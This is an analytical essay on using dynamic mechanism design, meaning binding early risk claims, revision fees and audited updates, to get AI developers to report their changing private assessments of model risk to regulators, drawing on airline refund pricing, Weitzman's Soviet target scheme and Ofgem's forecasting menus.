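# Eliciting an AI developer's changing private view of model risk: binding early claims and audited updates

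## The regulator's problem: a developer that learns first and in stages

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who know something the rule-maker does not. Its dynamic version deals with private knowledge that changes over time, as when a supplier's costs shift during a long contract. Pavan's *Dynamic Mechanism Design* lists trade, employment, regulation, taxation and finance as the field's usual subjects. Advanced AI poses a similar problem. The company that builds a model usually learns how capable and how dangerous it is before any authority does, and learns this gradually, over months of training, testing and use.

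The regulator, which economists call the principal, sets the rules and wants the information. It is often a government agency, but it can also be a standards body or a client that hires an auditor. The developer has a private assessment of its model's risk. Economists call this assessment the developer's type. After a week of internal tests, for instance, a developer might put the chance that its model could help a novice build a weapon at one in twenty, while the regulator has no estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists other information that developers often keep private, including the training data, the safety problems that arose during development and the results of internal evaluations.

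### From training plan to release

Before training starts, the developer knows how much computing power, which data and which methods it plans to use. The two main phases of training are pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as intended. From its plan, the developer can forecast pretraining loss fairly well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Labs rarely share even their pretraining loss.

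Models with similar pretraining loss can differ greatly in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Total computing power, which outsiders can sometimes estimate, is no better a guide. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training of OpenAI's o1-high probably used less than a tenth of the computing power that went into pretraining GPT-4o. It also reports that each operation in that later phase added far more capability than one in pretraining, so a single total can understate what a model can do. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites studies in which models with similar training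 compute budgets differ widely once post-training has drawn out their abilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes reliably predicting performance on particular tasks as a continuing challenge. At the planning stage, then, the developer is only slightly ahead of the regulator, because it knows how the model will be trained but has only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do.

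The developer's lead grows once training is under way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, reports that early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. Anthropic was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour internal review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Internal use of an early version began on February 24, 2026. Tests showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and Anthropic decided to give it only to a small number of partners for defensive work. The system card appeared on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. By then, selected outside groups, including government organisations, had tested the model, but the general public and most regulators had no comparable view of it.

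Those six weeks belong to a stage that outsiders find especially hard to observe. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of these signals. Internal versions may also have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, and staff can keep modifying them, so an assessment may no longer describe the system a month later. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site, and with drug development, where companies submit trial protocols and results before and during testing.

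Developers have commercial reasons to keep it this way. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that details of a model's family or computing budget could alert competitors to a new training run well before release, and that admitting a model works with little human oversight could attract regulators' attention. They think confidential reporting can solve most of the first problem, but concede that it cannot remove the second.

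Even the developer's own view is uncertain. Mythos Preview scored so high on many of the objectively marked tests that they stopped being informative, and Anthropic relied instead on trends and staff impressions. Late in the process, it also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. A private assessment therefore covers a range of possibilities, which a developer can report more or less frankly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same risk report put the central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was the outside reader of the private version. Its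 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public and private statements give similar numbers, but they would have different implications for a duty that starts at a factor of two.

### Why one report is not enough

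Suppose the regulator can ask for only one report and has to choose when. If it asks before training, even an honest developer can offer little more than a forecast of loss and a guess about the rest. If it asks after testing, the report will be better, but the developer will already be using the model internally and may have promised it to customers. A regulator that waited for the April document on Mythos Preview would have missed the decision about internal use. Bengio and colleagues call the general form of this problem the evidence dilemma. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

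A regulator could try to solve this by asking the developer twice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar scheme, in which developers would report current and upcoming training runs, risk assessments from before and after deployment, and incidents and near misses. Its main incentive is reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute information receive safety information from others. This rewards participation much more than accuracy, because a developer can contribute a report that leaves out the worst of what it knows.

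Another weakness of separate reports is that if the first doesn't bind the developer to anything, the developer may as well file whatever is convenient. The second report then arrives when the model is worth most and the developer has the most to lose by admitting bad news. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2017) restates a well-known result that when one side has private information, a series of short-term contracts cannot reproduce the best long-term contract. This suggests that the regulator can gain by making what happens at the second report depend on what the developer claimed in the first.

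### Mechanisms and truthful reports

A mechanism is a set of rules, announced in advance, that turns reports and audit results into permissions, duties and payments. For example, a developer that reports strong hacking abilities in its model might be allowed to release the model only to vetted partners and be required to pay for a second evaluation.

Pavan sets this up formally with a seller as the principal and a buyer as the informed party. In each period t the buyer privately learns a value θₜ. The type process is the probability law that governs these values: a distribution F₁ for the first one and, for each later period, a distribution Fₜ(θₜ | θₜ₋₁) that depends on the value before. The buyer then sends a message, and the mechanism assigns a quantity qₜ and a payment pₜ on the basis of all messages so far. The buyer's payoff in that period is

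θₜqₜ − pₜ,

and payoffs in later periods count for less, by a discount factor δ. For an AI developer, qₜ might stand for how widely it may deploy the model and pₜ for what it pays in fees.

A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is the developer's best choice at every stage. Formally, at each t and after each history, telling the truth from then on must give the developer an expected discounted payoff at least as high as any other reporting plan. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in week ten then does at least as well by reporting it that week as by withholding it until release. This condition is stricter than the one for a single report because it must also rule out combinations of lies, such as an optimistic early claim followed by a carefully timed correction.

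To get honest reports, the regulator usually has to leave the developer some gain, called an information rent, so that misreporting does not leave it better off. For example, if a developer could avoid expensive security controls by calling a risky model safe, the regulator may have to offer a quicker decision or a lower fee for admitting the risk.

The regulator could use any number of forms, menus and questionnaires, but the revelation principle means it does not have to compare them all. Any mechanism can be replaced by one that asks the developer directly for its private assessment. The new mechanism gives each answer the treatment that a developer with that assessment would have obtained under the old rules, whether it responded to them honestly or not. Lying brings no advantage, because any outcome a lie could secure was already available under the old rules, and the developer preferred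 a different one. For example, if developers always report risk one grade too low and the regulator corrects for this by treating each grade as the one above, asking for the true grade and treating it as reported gives the same result.

The principle allows economists to search for the best mechanism among truthful ones alone without missing a better one, but it does not imply that developers will be honest. It depends on a regulator that keeps its word, and Pavan invokes it on the ground that the principal, here the regulator, can commit. If the regulator could read an honest early report and then impose harsher terms than it had announced, the developer would have good reason not to file an honest report.

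### The three-step proposal

Applied to AI risk, the theory suggests a scheme in three steps.

1. The developer makes a forward commitment, an early claim about capability or risk that fixes the terms it will face later, such as the depth of testing or the conditions for release.
2. The developer learns privately. Training, internal tests and use shift its assessment, and the regulator does not see the shift.
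3. The developer files an audited update, a later report that revises the early claim and that an outside evaluation may check. If the news is worse than the claim, the developer pays a revision fee, in money or in tighter conditions.

The early claim gives the regulator something to act on before the important decisions, and the update lets the developer replace that claim when it has better information. The revision fee must be high enough to make the early claim meaningful, but not so high that a developer with bad news has a reason to hide it.

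Laws and company policies already contain some of these pieces. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could carry out the check in the third step. The binding claim and the fee would have to come from elsewhere.

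### What the scheme takes for granted

The theory's predictions for such a scheme depend on six assumptions.

- The regulator knows the type process. Bergemann and Välimäki assume a common prior, meaning that both sides start from the same probabilities, and they also assume that everyone knows how types change from one period to the next. An AI regulator would need to know how often a model that looks harmless after pretraining turns out to be dangerous after reinforcement learning.
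- The developer is rational. It draws correct conclusions from its own tests and chooses the reporting plan with the highest expected payoff.
- The developer is stationary, in the sense that its aims and its way of learning stay the same from the first report to the last.
- The regulator keeps its word, including when an honest report makes it regret the terms it offered.
- Penalties are usable. Most of the literature, as Pavan notes, lets the principal use payments to reward truthful reporting, and a revision fee is of little use if the regulator cannot collect it.
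- Audits are informative, so that a false report is more likely than a true one to produce a bad result.

The last of these, the audit, is an addition to the basic theory. In the simple model Pavan presents, payments alone make it worthwhile to tell the truth. Experience so far suggests some caution about how much an audit can add. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access, yet much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted from it had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine it.

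Economists built most of this theory for sales, procurement and utility regulation. The leading example in Bergemann and Välimäki is a seller facing buyers whose demand changes over time, as with gym memberships and mobile phone contracts. Applying the results to AI disclosure is an inference, except where a paper models AI directly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for example, treats AI regulation as a mechanism design problem in which providers hold private information about their data, weights and training procedures. It uses credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, to work out which regulations a mechanism can implement.

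A buyer privately knows how much a service would benefit it, and the seller can tell buyers apart because those who value the service more will pay more. A developer's private assessment instead concerns harm that would fall largely on other people, and Bengio and colleagues describe legal liability for such harm as unclear. A developer that believes its model is dangerous may want to release it just as much as one that believes its model is safe, unless fees, liability or the prospect of an audit make releasing a dangerous model worse for the developer itself.

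## Early claims as a choice between terms

A regulator whose developers all want the lighter rules has much the same problem as an airline. Airlines would like to charge business travellers more than holidaymakers, but anyone can claim to be on holiday. So they sell tickets early, before travellers are sure of their plans, and offer a choice between a cheap non-refundable ticket and an expensive refundable one. A traveller who picks the refundable ticket reveals some doubt about the trip. Economists call this sequential screening because it separates people by the terms they choose before they have learned everything.

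### Tickets with and without refunds

*Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies a seller whose buyers know only the probability distribution of their value for the good when they sign a contract, and learn the value itself afterwards. A working version of the paper (Courty and Li, 1998) gives the example of an airline. Half the potential passengers are leisure travellers, who value a ticket at $600 for certain. The other half are business travellers, who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing. Carrying one more passenger costs the airline very little.

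Suppose there are 50 leisure travellers and 50 business travellers. If the airline waits until they all know their plans, it cannot tell them apart and has to charge a single price. The best price is $600, which brings in $45,000 from the 50 leisure travellers and the 25 business travellers who turn out to need the trip. If it sells early, it can offer a $600 ticket with no refund and a $1,000 ticket with a full refund. Business travellers prefer the refundable ticket, because the cheap one is worth only $500 to them on average. Leisure travellers gain nothing from either ticket, and Courty and Li assume they take the cheap one. The airline then collects $30,000 from leisure travellers and $25,000 from the business travellers who fly, for a total of $55,000. Courty and Li put the gain at a third, which is right if the two groups are equally common among the people who actually fly. The 25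 business travellers who fly would have saved $400 each with the cheap ticket, but they could not have known that when they chose.

In general, a refund contract consists of an advance payment a and a refund k. Once the buyer learns the value v, they travel if v is above k and otherwise take the refund. On average the contract is worth

E[max(k, v)] − a

to the buyer. Courty and Li use this formula for two ways in which buyers can differ. In one, business travellers are likelier to have high values: whatever price one names, a business traveller is at least as likely as a leisure traveller to value the trip above it. In the other, both groups have the same average value, but business travellers are more uncertain about theirs.

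In both cases a business traveller gets more out of any given contract than a leisure traveller does. If high values are likelier, the average of max(k, v) is higher. Greater uncertainty also raises it, because the refund limits the loss when the trip falls through and leaves the gain intact when it does not. The airline can therefore set the leisure ticket so that leisure travellers gain nothing, but business travellers could always buy that ticket too and come out ahead. To stop them, the airline has to leave them an information rent. If G_L(v) and G_H(v) are the chances that a leisure and a business traveller's value falls below v, and k_L is the refund on the leisure ticket, the rent is the sum of the differences G_L(v) − G_H(v) over all values above k_L:

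R(k_L) = ∫ [G_L(v) − G_H(v)] dv, for v from k_L upwards.

The rent depends only on the leisure ticket, so the airline distorts only that ticket. It sets the refund on the business ticket equal to the cost of a seat, and business travellers fly exactly when the trip is worth more to them than the seat costs. When business travellers are likelier to have high values, a higher leisure refund always reduces the rent. The airline therefore sets that refund above the cost of a seat, and some leisure travellers return seats they value at more than that cost. When business travellers are only more uncertain about their values, the rent is typically largest at a mid-range refund and falls on either side. If seats are cheap, the airline then sets a very low refund, and leisure travellers take even some trips that are worth less to them than the seat costs. This matches the familiar cheap, nonrefundable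 ticket. How far the airline distorts the refund in either direction depends on how much a buyer's early knowledge reveals about the later value.

The early choice must bind the buyer. Courty and Li note that if buyers could walk away without loss after learning their value, no advance payment could exceed its refund. Every buyer would then end up with the same contract, so simple refund menus would not work.

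### A low-risk claim and its price

In AI regulation, a claim of low risk can work like the cheap ticket, with lighter conditions now and a revision fee later if the claim proves too optimistic. A claim of high risk works like the flexible ticket, with heavier conditions at first and no fee for bad news later. Unlike an airline, the regulator mostly wants information, and any revenue is incidental. It also does little harm if a few people fly who shouldn't, whereas a developer that sticks to an outdated claim of safety may expose many other people to harm. It therefore makes sense to base the later conditions on what the model can actually do, and to use the fee to penalize a wrong claim.

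In a simple example, two developers are each about to train a model. The chance that a dangerous capability emerges is 0.1 for the optimistic developer and 0.5 for the pessimistic one. Each developer knows its own chance, while the regulator knows both numbers but not which developer has which. Before training starts, each developer claims either low or high risk. A low-risk claim brings lighter conditions until training ends, worth 3 to either developer (say, in millions of dollars). A high-risk claim brings the ordinary conditions, worth 0. After training, the regulator verifies free of charge whether the capability has emerged, and from then on the conditions depend only on the result. A developer that claimed low risk also pays the revision fee r if the capability has emerged. An audit that cost money or made mistakes would change the calculation.

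A developer with chance p expects to gain 3 − pr by claiming low risk and 0 by claiming high risk. For the pessimist, the expected gain from claiming low risk is 3 − 0.5r, which is zero or less when r is at least 6. For the optimist, it is 3 − 0.1r, which is zero or more when r is at most 30. Any fee r from 6 to 30 therefore separates them, if an indifferent developer makes the claim that fits its assessment.

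| Revision fee r | Optimist's gain from claiming low risk | Pessimist's gain from claiming low risk | Who claims low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.6 | 1 | both |
| 6 | 2.4 | 0 | optimist |
| 15 | 1.5 | −4.5 | optimist |
| 30 | 0 | −12 | optimist |
| 40 | −1 | −17 | neither |

The regulator learns nothing if the fee is so low that everyone claims low risk or so high that nobody does. If a low-risk claim has benefit b, the fee must lie between b divided by the pessimist's chance and b divided by the optimist's. This range shrinks as the two assessments get closer. If the pessimist's chance were 0.12 instead of 0.5, only fees from 25 to 30 would work.

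At a fee of 6, the optimist expects to pay 0.6 and keeps an information rent of 2.4. The regulator could remove this rent by raising the fee to 30, or by keeping the fee at 6 and charging 2.4 in advance for every low-risk claim. The pessimist would still claim honestly, but the optimist would gain nothing from claiming low risk, and if its chance of paying the fee were 0.11 instead of 0.1, it would claim high risk. The rent is thus partly a margin for error, and a regulator that cares more about information than money may leave it in place.

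An advance charge is more useful when the regulator cannot collect a large fee. A fee of 4 alone does not separate the developers, because the pessimist still expects to gain 1 by claiming low risk. If the regulator also charges 1 for making the claim, the pessimist's expected gain falls to zero and the optimist's is still 1.6. The charge and fee together correspond to the advance payment and refund in Courty and Li's contracts.

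Their second case, in which buyers differ in uncertainty, requires several degrees of danger. If a capability either emerges or does not, two developers with the same chance of producing it are identical. Suppose instead that an evaluation scores models from 0 to 4 and that two developers both expect a 2 on average. One is retraining a familiar model and is sure it will score 2. The other is trying a new training method and is equally likely to get 0 or 4. The regulator could charge a fee f for each point of difference between the early claim and the final score, and sell exemptions from the fee in advance. The first developer would expect to pay no fee and would not buy an exemption. The second would expect to pay 2f and would buy an exemption at any lower price. The regulator would learn from these choices which of two projects with the same expected score might produce a 4, and so where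 to concentrate its testing.

### A target that the manager chooses

Developers could also choose from a continuous range of claims. Soviet planners introduced such a scheme in 1971, and Weitzman worked out its properties in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976). Under the older system, a factory manager had good reason to make production look difficult, because a low target made the bonus easy to earn. The reform let the manager choose the target and tied the bonus to both the target and the result.

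Planners set a tentative target, a tentative bonus and three bonus rates, α < β < γ. The manager may then replace the tentative target with a new one, ŷ. The planned bonus rises by β for each unit ŷ is above the tentative target and falls by β for each unit it is below. After production, the manager receives α for each unit of output above ŷ and loses γ for each unit below it. A manager who knew exactly what the factory would produce would choose that amount as the target. A lower target would earn α instead of β on each unit produced above it, and a higher one would gain β but lose γ on each unit not delivered.

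If output is uncertain, the manager has to weigh the two kinds of mistake. Suppose they raise the target by one small unit. If the factory reaches the target anyway, the unit earns β instead of α, a gain of β − α. If the factory falls short, the manager collects β for the higher target but pays γ for the larger shortfall, a loss of γ − β. Let m be the chance of missing the target. The best target is the one at which the expected gain and loss are equal:

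(1 − m)(β − α) = m(γ − β), which gives m = (β − α)/(γ − α).

The scheme thus elicits a quantile, the level of output that the factory will fall short of with probability m, and the planners choose m when they set the rates. The Soviet rules required α to be at least 30 per cent below β and γ at least 30 per cent above it. At exactly 30 per cent, with rates of 0.7, 1 and 1.3, m is one half and the manager reports the median. Rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.9 lower m to one in ten.

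Weitzman suggests using the scheme for contracts to build an experimental nuclear reactor, where the government wants an honest early estimate of the cost. Since a lower cost is better, y is then minus the cost. A regulator could do the same with a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. With rates of 0.9, 1 and 1.9, the developer would name the score it thinks its model has a one in ten chance of exceeding. Weitzman's advice on choosing the rates also applies here. They should be proportional to the value of an unexpected extra unit (α), the value of a unit promised in advance (β) and the loss from an unexpected shortfall (γ). If it would be very harmful for a model to score higher than claimed, γ should be high, and developers will then name cautiously high scores.

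The revision-fee example is a simple case of the same scheme. By claiming low risk instead of high risk, a developer gains 3 if the capability does not emerge and loses r − 3 if it does. Substituting these for β − α and γ − β gives a cut-off of 3/r, so a developer claims low risk if it puts the chance of the capability emerging below 3/r. The cut-off is 0.5 at a fee of r = 6 and 0.1 at r = 30. From the claim, the regulator learns only whether the developer's assessment is above or below the cut-off. At a fee of 6, developers with assessments of 0.02 and 0.4 would both claim low risk.

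Weitzman's basic model treats output as beyond the manager's control. If extra effort can raise output at a cost below γ per unit, the manager will make up any shortfall, and output will at least meet the target. This helps planners, who can then rely on the target, but it might not help an AI regulator. A developer whose model is about to exceed its forecast risk score might improve the safeguards or might test the model less thoroughly, and the payment formula rewards both. A manager who dislikes risk will also choose a lower target than the formula predicts. *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (Snowberger, 1977), a comment on Weitzman's article, extends the analysis to such managers and to planners who adjust later targets in light of earlier results.

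Weitzman thought the scheme was a clever innovation but wanted to see how it worked in practice. Sporadic reports suggested that some enterprises had trouble understanding or applying it, and that planners were unsure how strictly to enforce the bonus formula when something unforeseen happened.

### Ofgem's menus

British energy regulation provides a longer practical record. The regulator, Ofgem, limits what the monopolies that run the gas and electricity networks may recover from customers. It sets each company an allowance for total spending over several years, and the company keeps part of whatever it does not spend, which gives it a reason to exaggerate its needs. From 2004, Ofgem used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive to make honest forecasts more profitable. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) hears appeals against Ofgem's decisions, and its *British Gas Trading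 Limited* describes how the menu worked for local electricity networks in the eight years to 2023.

Ofgem compared each company's forecast with its own estimate of efficient spending. The higher the forecast was relative to this estimate, the smaller the share of any underspend the company could keep. The company's allowance was three quarters of Ofgem's estimate plus one quarter of the forecast. The company also received an upfront reward for a low forecast or paid a penalty for a high one. The table shows part of the result, in millions of pounds for every £100 million in Ofgem's estimate.

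| Actual spending | Forecast 90 | Forecast 100 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | **8.0** | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 | **1.7** | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| 110 | −5.1 | −4.3 | **−4.1** | −4.3 | −5.1 |
| 120 | −11.6 | −10.3 | −9.6 | **−9.3** | −9.6 |
| 130 | −18.1 | −16.3 | −15.1 | −14.3 | **−14.1** |

In each row, the forecast that matches actual spending earns the best payoff, shown in bold. A company that expects to spend 100 but forecasts 110 gets an allowance of 102.5. It keeps 55 per cent of the 2.5 it does not spend, or about 1.4, and an upfront reward of 0.1 brings its total to 1.5. An honest forecast of 100 leaves nothing unspent but earns an upfront reward of 1.7. Without the upfront payments, the company would gain the most, 3.4, by forecasting 130, the highest figure on the menu.

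Ofgem, the regulator, reported in a workshop presentation, *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), that companies' forecasts for the control periods then under way had nevertheless been systematically higher than the costs they had since come to expect. The gaps ranged from 1 to 23 per cent, depending on the sector and on whether Ofgem had accepted the company's plan early. Ofgem acknowledged that some of the difference could be due to genuine savings and better service. A company may forecast honestly and later find a cheaper way to do the work, so the figures cannot show how much of the gap was exaggeration.

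The menu had at least two weaknesses that could explain some of it. One was that companies gained very little by forecasting honestly. In the table, a company that will spend 100 loses only 0.2 by forecasting 110 instead of 100. Ofgem calculated that under its menu for gas distribution, a company that spent £85 million after forecasting £105 million lost just £0.3 million by overforecasting. Avoiding such a small loss could easily matter less to a company than guarding against running short or trying to influence Ofgem in other ways. Ofgem considered a steeper menu that would have raised the loss to £2 million, but was concerned that even small disagreements with its estimate could then bring severe penalties.

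The other weakness was that companies could affect the estimate against which Ofgem judged them. Each row of the table takes Ofgem's estimate as given, but the CMA explains that Ofgem started by comparing the companies' own submissions and took the upper quartile for efficiency as its benchmark. Suppose a company expecting to spend 100 forecasts 110, and this raises Ofgem's estimate from 100 to 102. By the menu's formulas, the company's payoff rises from 1.7 to about 2.7, which is more than it would get from an honest forecast. One company among fourteen might not move the benchmark that far, but several exaggerating at once could.

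Ofgem also changed the menu after companies had submitted their plans. It had cut its estimates of efficient spending so far that no company still in the process would have earned a reward. It then moved the break-even point from 100 to 102.9, which was worth about £290 million to the companies. British Gas, which buys network services, appealed, arguing that a reward announced after the forecasts could not have improved them. The CMA agreed that the change came too late to affect those forecasts, but held that Ofgem was entitled to consider its credibility in future rounds. However, it objected to the size of the change. According to *Electricity distribution*, an account of the ruling by the consultancy Oxera, the decision reduced the companies' revenue by around £105 million.

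In December 2018, Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* proposed abolishing the menu. The trade magazine Utility Week (2019) gives two reasons: the menu had not prevented excessive forecasts, and it ignored the quality of the plans behind them. Citizens Advice, a consumer body, supported the decision. SP Energy Networks, one of the companies, thought the menu was flawed but better than the proposed alternative.

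The replacement relies less on what companies choose to reveal. Ofgem now lets a company keep more of its savings when Ofgem can estimate the costs with confidence, for instance from past spending or from similar companies. In the workshop's illustration, a company keeps 50 per cent of any savings on 600 of planned spending that Ofgem can estimate with confidence and none on the other 400, so its overall share is 30 per cent. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) also replaced some forecasts with indexation, so that allowances automatically follow interest rates and the prices of labour and materials. Companies still request more than they receive. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem allowed 85 per cent of the baseline spending they requested in the latest round, compared with 84 per cent in the round before.

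An AI regulator could not easily abandon menus as Ofgem did. Ofgem can compare fourteen similar electricity networks and look up what each spent in previous years. A regulator assessing a new model's dangerous capabilities may have no past figures and only a handful of comparable developers, so it would depend more on the developer's own claim. Ofgem's experience doesn't rule out menus for AI, but it suggests making the reward for honesty large enough to notice and measuring the outcome independently of the claims.

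### One choice or two

In *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), the economist Roland Fryer starts from the regulator's lack of information and argues that current laws can make things worse. Fryer writes that some companies have abandoned hiring algorithms that selected candidates more on merit than people did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. Fryer proposes letting AI companies choose between two tracks. On the first, a company accepts full transparency towards a certified auditor in return for lighter compliance. On the second, it keeps its affairs private but is strictly liable for harm, with penalties that reflect the full cost to society. A risky company should prefer the second track, because on the first the auditor would discover the risk and the company would face ruin.

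Strict liability alone would not produce this sorting, because it costs a risky company more than a safe one. The penalty on the first track must be larger than the liability on the second. In the example with the two developers, suppose the first track is worth 3, and that if the dangerous capability emerges, a developer faces a penalty D on the first track or liability h on the second. The pessimist stays off the first track if 3 − 0.5D is no more than −0.5h, and the optimist chooses it if 3 − 0.1D is at least −0.1h. The penalty must therefore exceed the liability by at least 6 and at most 30.

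The penalty has an upper limit only because developers are still learning whether their models are dangerous. If every developer knew for certain, one with a safe model would never pay the penalty, and the regulator could make it as large as it liked. But an optimistic developer with a one in ten chance of bad news might have to pay. If the penalty exceeded the liability by 100, that developer would expect to lose 10 to gain 3, so it would choose the private track, as the pessimistic developer does. A penalty that ruins every developer caught with a dangerous model is therefore too harsh if the auditor cannot tell whether a developer hid the danger or discovered it late.

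Each company chooses from Fryer's menu only once. Suppose that 100 optimistic developers choose light rules and 100 pessimistic developers choose heavy ones, as intended. On average, 10 of the optimists will turn out to have dangerous models, and 50 of the pessimists will turn out to have safe ones. All 200 developers chose honestly, but 60 are now under rules that don't fit their models. Transparency might eventually reveal the 10 dangerous models on the light track, but until then their developers have a strong incentive to avoid looking for bad news.

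A second stage gives these developers an affordable way to report what they have learned. A developer on the lighter track that discovers the capability can report it, pay the revision fee and move to tighter conditions. A pessimistic developer whose model proves safe can ask for looser conditions. The regulator can then reserve the ruinous penalty for developers that conceal bad news, if its checks are good enough to catch them.

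## Why early information costs more to elicit than later information

A second report lets a developer correct its first, but the regulator must then make honesty worthwhile in both. In the standard theory, this costs much less than twice as much as eliciting one report. The developer earns an information rent on what it knew when it accepted the terms, and later news adds to that rent only to the extent that the developer could already predict it from its early assessment. Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka proved the general version of this result in 2014.

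### The envelope formula

The developer makes its early claim in period 0. As before, its payoff in period k is θₖqₖ − pₖ, where θₖ is the value to the developer of a unit of deployment, qₖ is the number of units allowed, and pₖ is the fees it pays. If liability or fees make the developer pay for the harm its model does, θₖ falls as the developer grows more worried about the model.

The impulse response Iₖ is the change in the assessment k periods later, θₖ, per unit of a small change in the early assessment, θ₀, with everything in between held fixed. If raising θ₀ by 0.1 would raise θ₃ by 0.05, then I₃ is 0.5. I₀ is always 1.

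Let V(θ₀) be the total payoff that a truthful developer expects when it makes its early claim. In any incentive-compatible mechanism, and under mild technical conditions, its slope is

V′(θ₀) = E[q₀ + δI₁q₁ + δ²I₂q₂ + …].

The left side is the extra payoff from a slightly better first assessment. Each term on the right is the deployment allowed in one period, multiplied by how much the better first assessment still matters in that period and discounted by δ for the delay. E is the average over the news the developer may receive.

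The formula comes from comparing two developers whose first assessments differ by a tiny amount e. The better-placed developer could claim to be the other, then report later news as if it had started from there. It would receive the same permissions and pay the same fees, but would value each unit of deployment in period k by about eIₖ more. To keep it honest, the regulator must leave it at least this extra value, summed over all deployment in all periods. The worse-placed developer could likewise copy the better-placed one, which sets a matching upper limit. As e shrinks, the two limits converge to the formula.

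In this model, the temptation that is expensive to counter is for developers with good prospects to understate them and get cheaper terms, much as Ofgem's network companies had reason to exaggerate their costs.

Payments do not appear in the formula, so two mechanisms that grant the same permissions must give developers the same expected payoffs, apart from a constant that is the same for all of them. Postponing fees or turning them into refunds therefore does not reduce the differences in rent between developers. The regulator can reduce those differences only by changing the permissions. Courty and Li's rent depended only on the leisure ticket, which is a two-period case of the same result.

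### How fast the advantage fades

The simplest changing type follows an autoregressive process,

θₖ = φθₖ₋₁ + εₖ,

where φ is the share of the last assessment that carries over and εₖ is a shock independent of everything before it. A head start of e is worth φe after one period and φ²e after two, so Iₖ = φᵏ. The last column of the table adds up the impulse responses from period 0 to period 6. This is the extra rent for each unit of difference in the first assessment if the regulator allows one unit of deployment per period and nobody discounts the future.

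| φ | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | After 6 | Total, periods 0 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.016 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A regulator that regards rent as a cost will hold deployment below the efficient level to reduce it. Suppose that allowing q units costs the public q²/2, so that the efficient amount is θₖ. If the regulator allows slightly less in period k to developers that started at θ₀, copying them becomes less attractive to every developer that started higher. It saves Iₖ on each of those, a share 1 − F(θ₀) of the total, where F is the distribution of first assessments. It loses θₖ − qₖ on each developer that did start at θ₀, of which there are f(θ₀), the density at that point. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

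qₖ = θₖ − Iₖ(1 − F(θ₀))/f(θ₀).

If first assessments are evenly spread between 1 and 2, a developer that starts at 1.5 gets 0.5 less than the efficient amount in the first period. After six periods, the shortfall is 0.27 if φ is 0.9 and 0.008 if φ is 0.5. A developer that starts at 2 never has a shortfall, because there is no developer with a higher first assessment that could copy it.

This affects when an AI regulator should fix its terms. A training plan reveals little about the finished model, so the impulse response from planning to final testing may well be small. Terms fixed at the planning stage would then leave developers little rent. The developer's assessment probably changes much less once testing is over. If the regulator waits until then to fix the terms, everything the developer learned in training counts as early information, and the regulator has to pay for all of it.

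The impulse response can be large even when the early assessment predicts the later one poorly. If θ₁ equals θ₀ plus a shock, the impulse response is 1 however large the shock. A developer with very unpredictable test results would then still keep all of its initial advantage on average. The advantage can also grow. In an example from Pavan, Segal and Toikka, the later assessment is a curved function of the earlier one, and the shortfall grows from one period to the next where the curve's slope exceeds 1. Training that compounds small early differences between models could have this effect. The impulse response can even be negative, as it was for some of Courty and Li's leisure travellers, which is why the airline let them fly too often.

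### A monopoly with changing costs

The theory began with a study of regulation, Baron and Besanko's *Regulation and Information in a Continuing Relationship* (1984), in which only the regulated firm can see how its costs change over time. The regulator commits to a pricing policy for the whole relationship, and the best policy depends on what Baron and Besanko call an informativeness measure, a two-period version of the impulse response.

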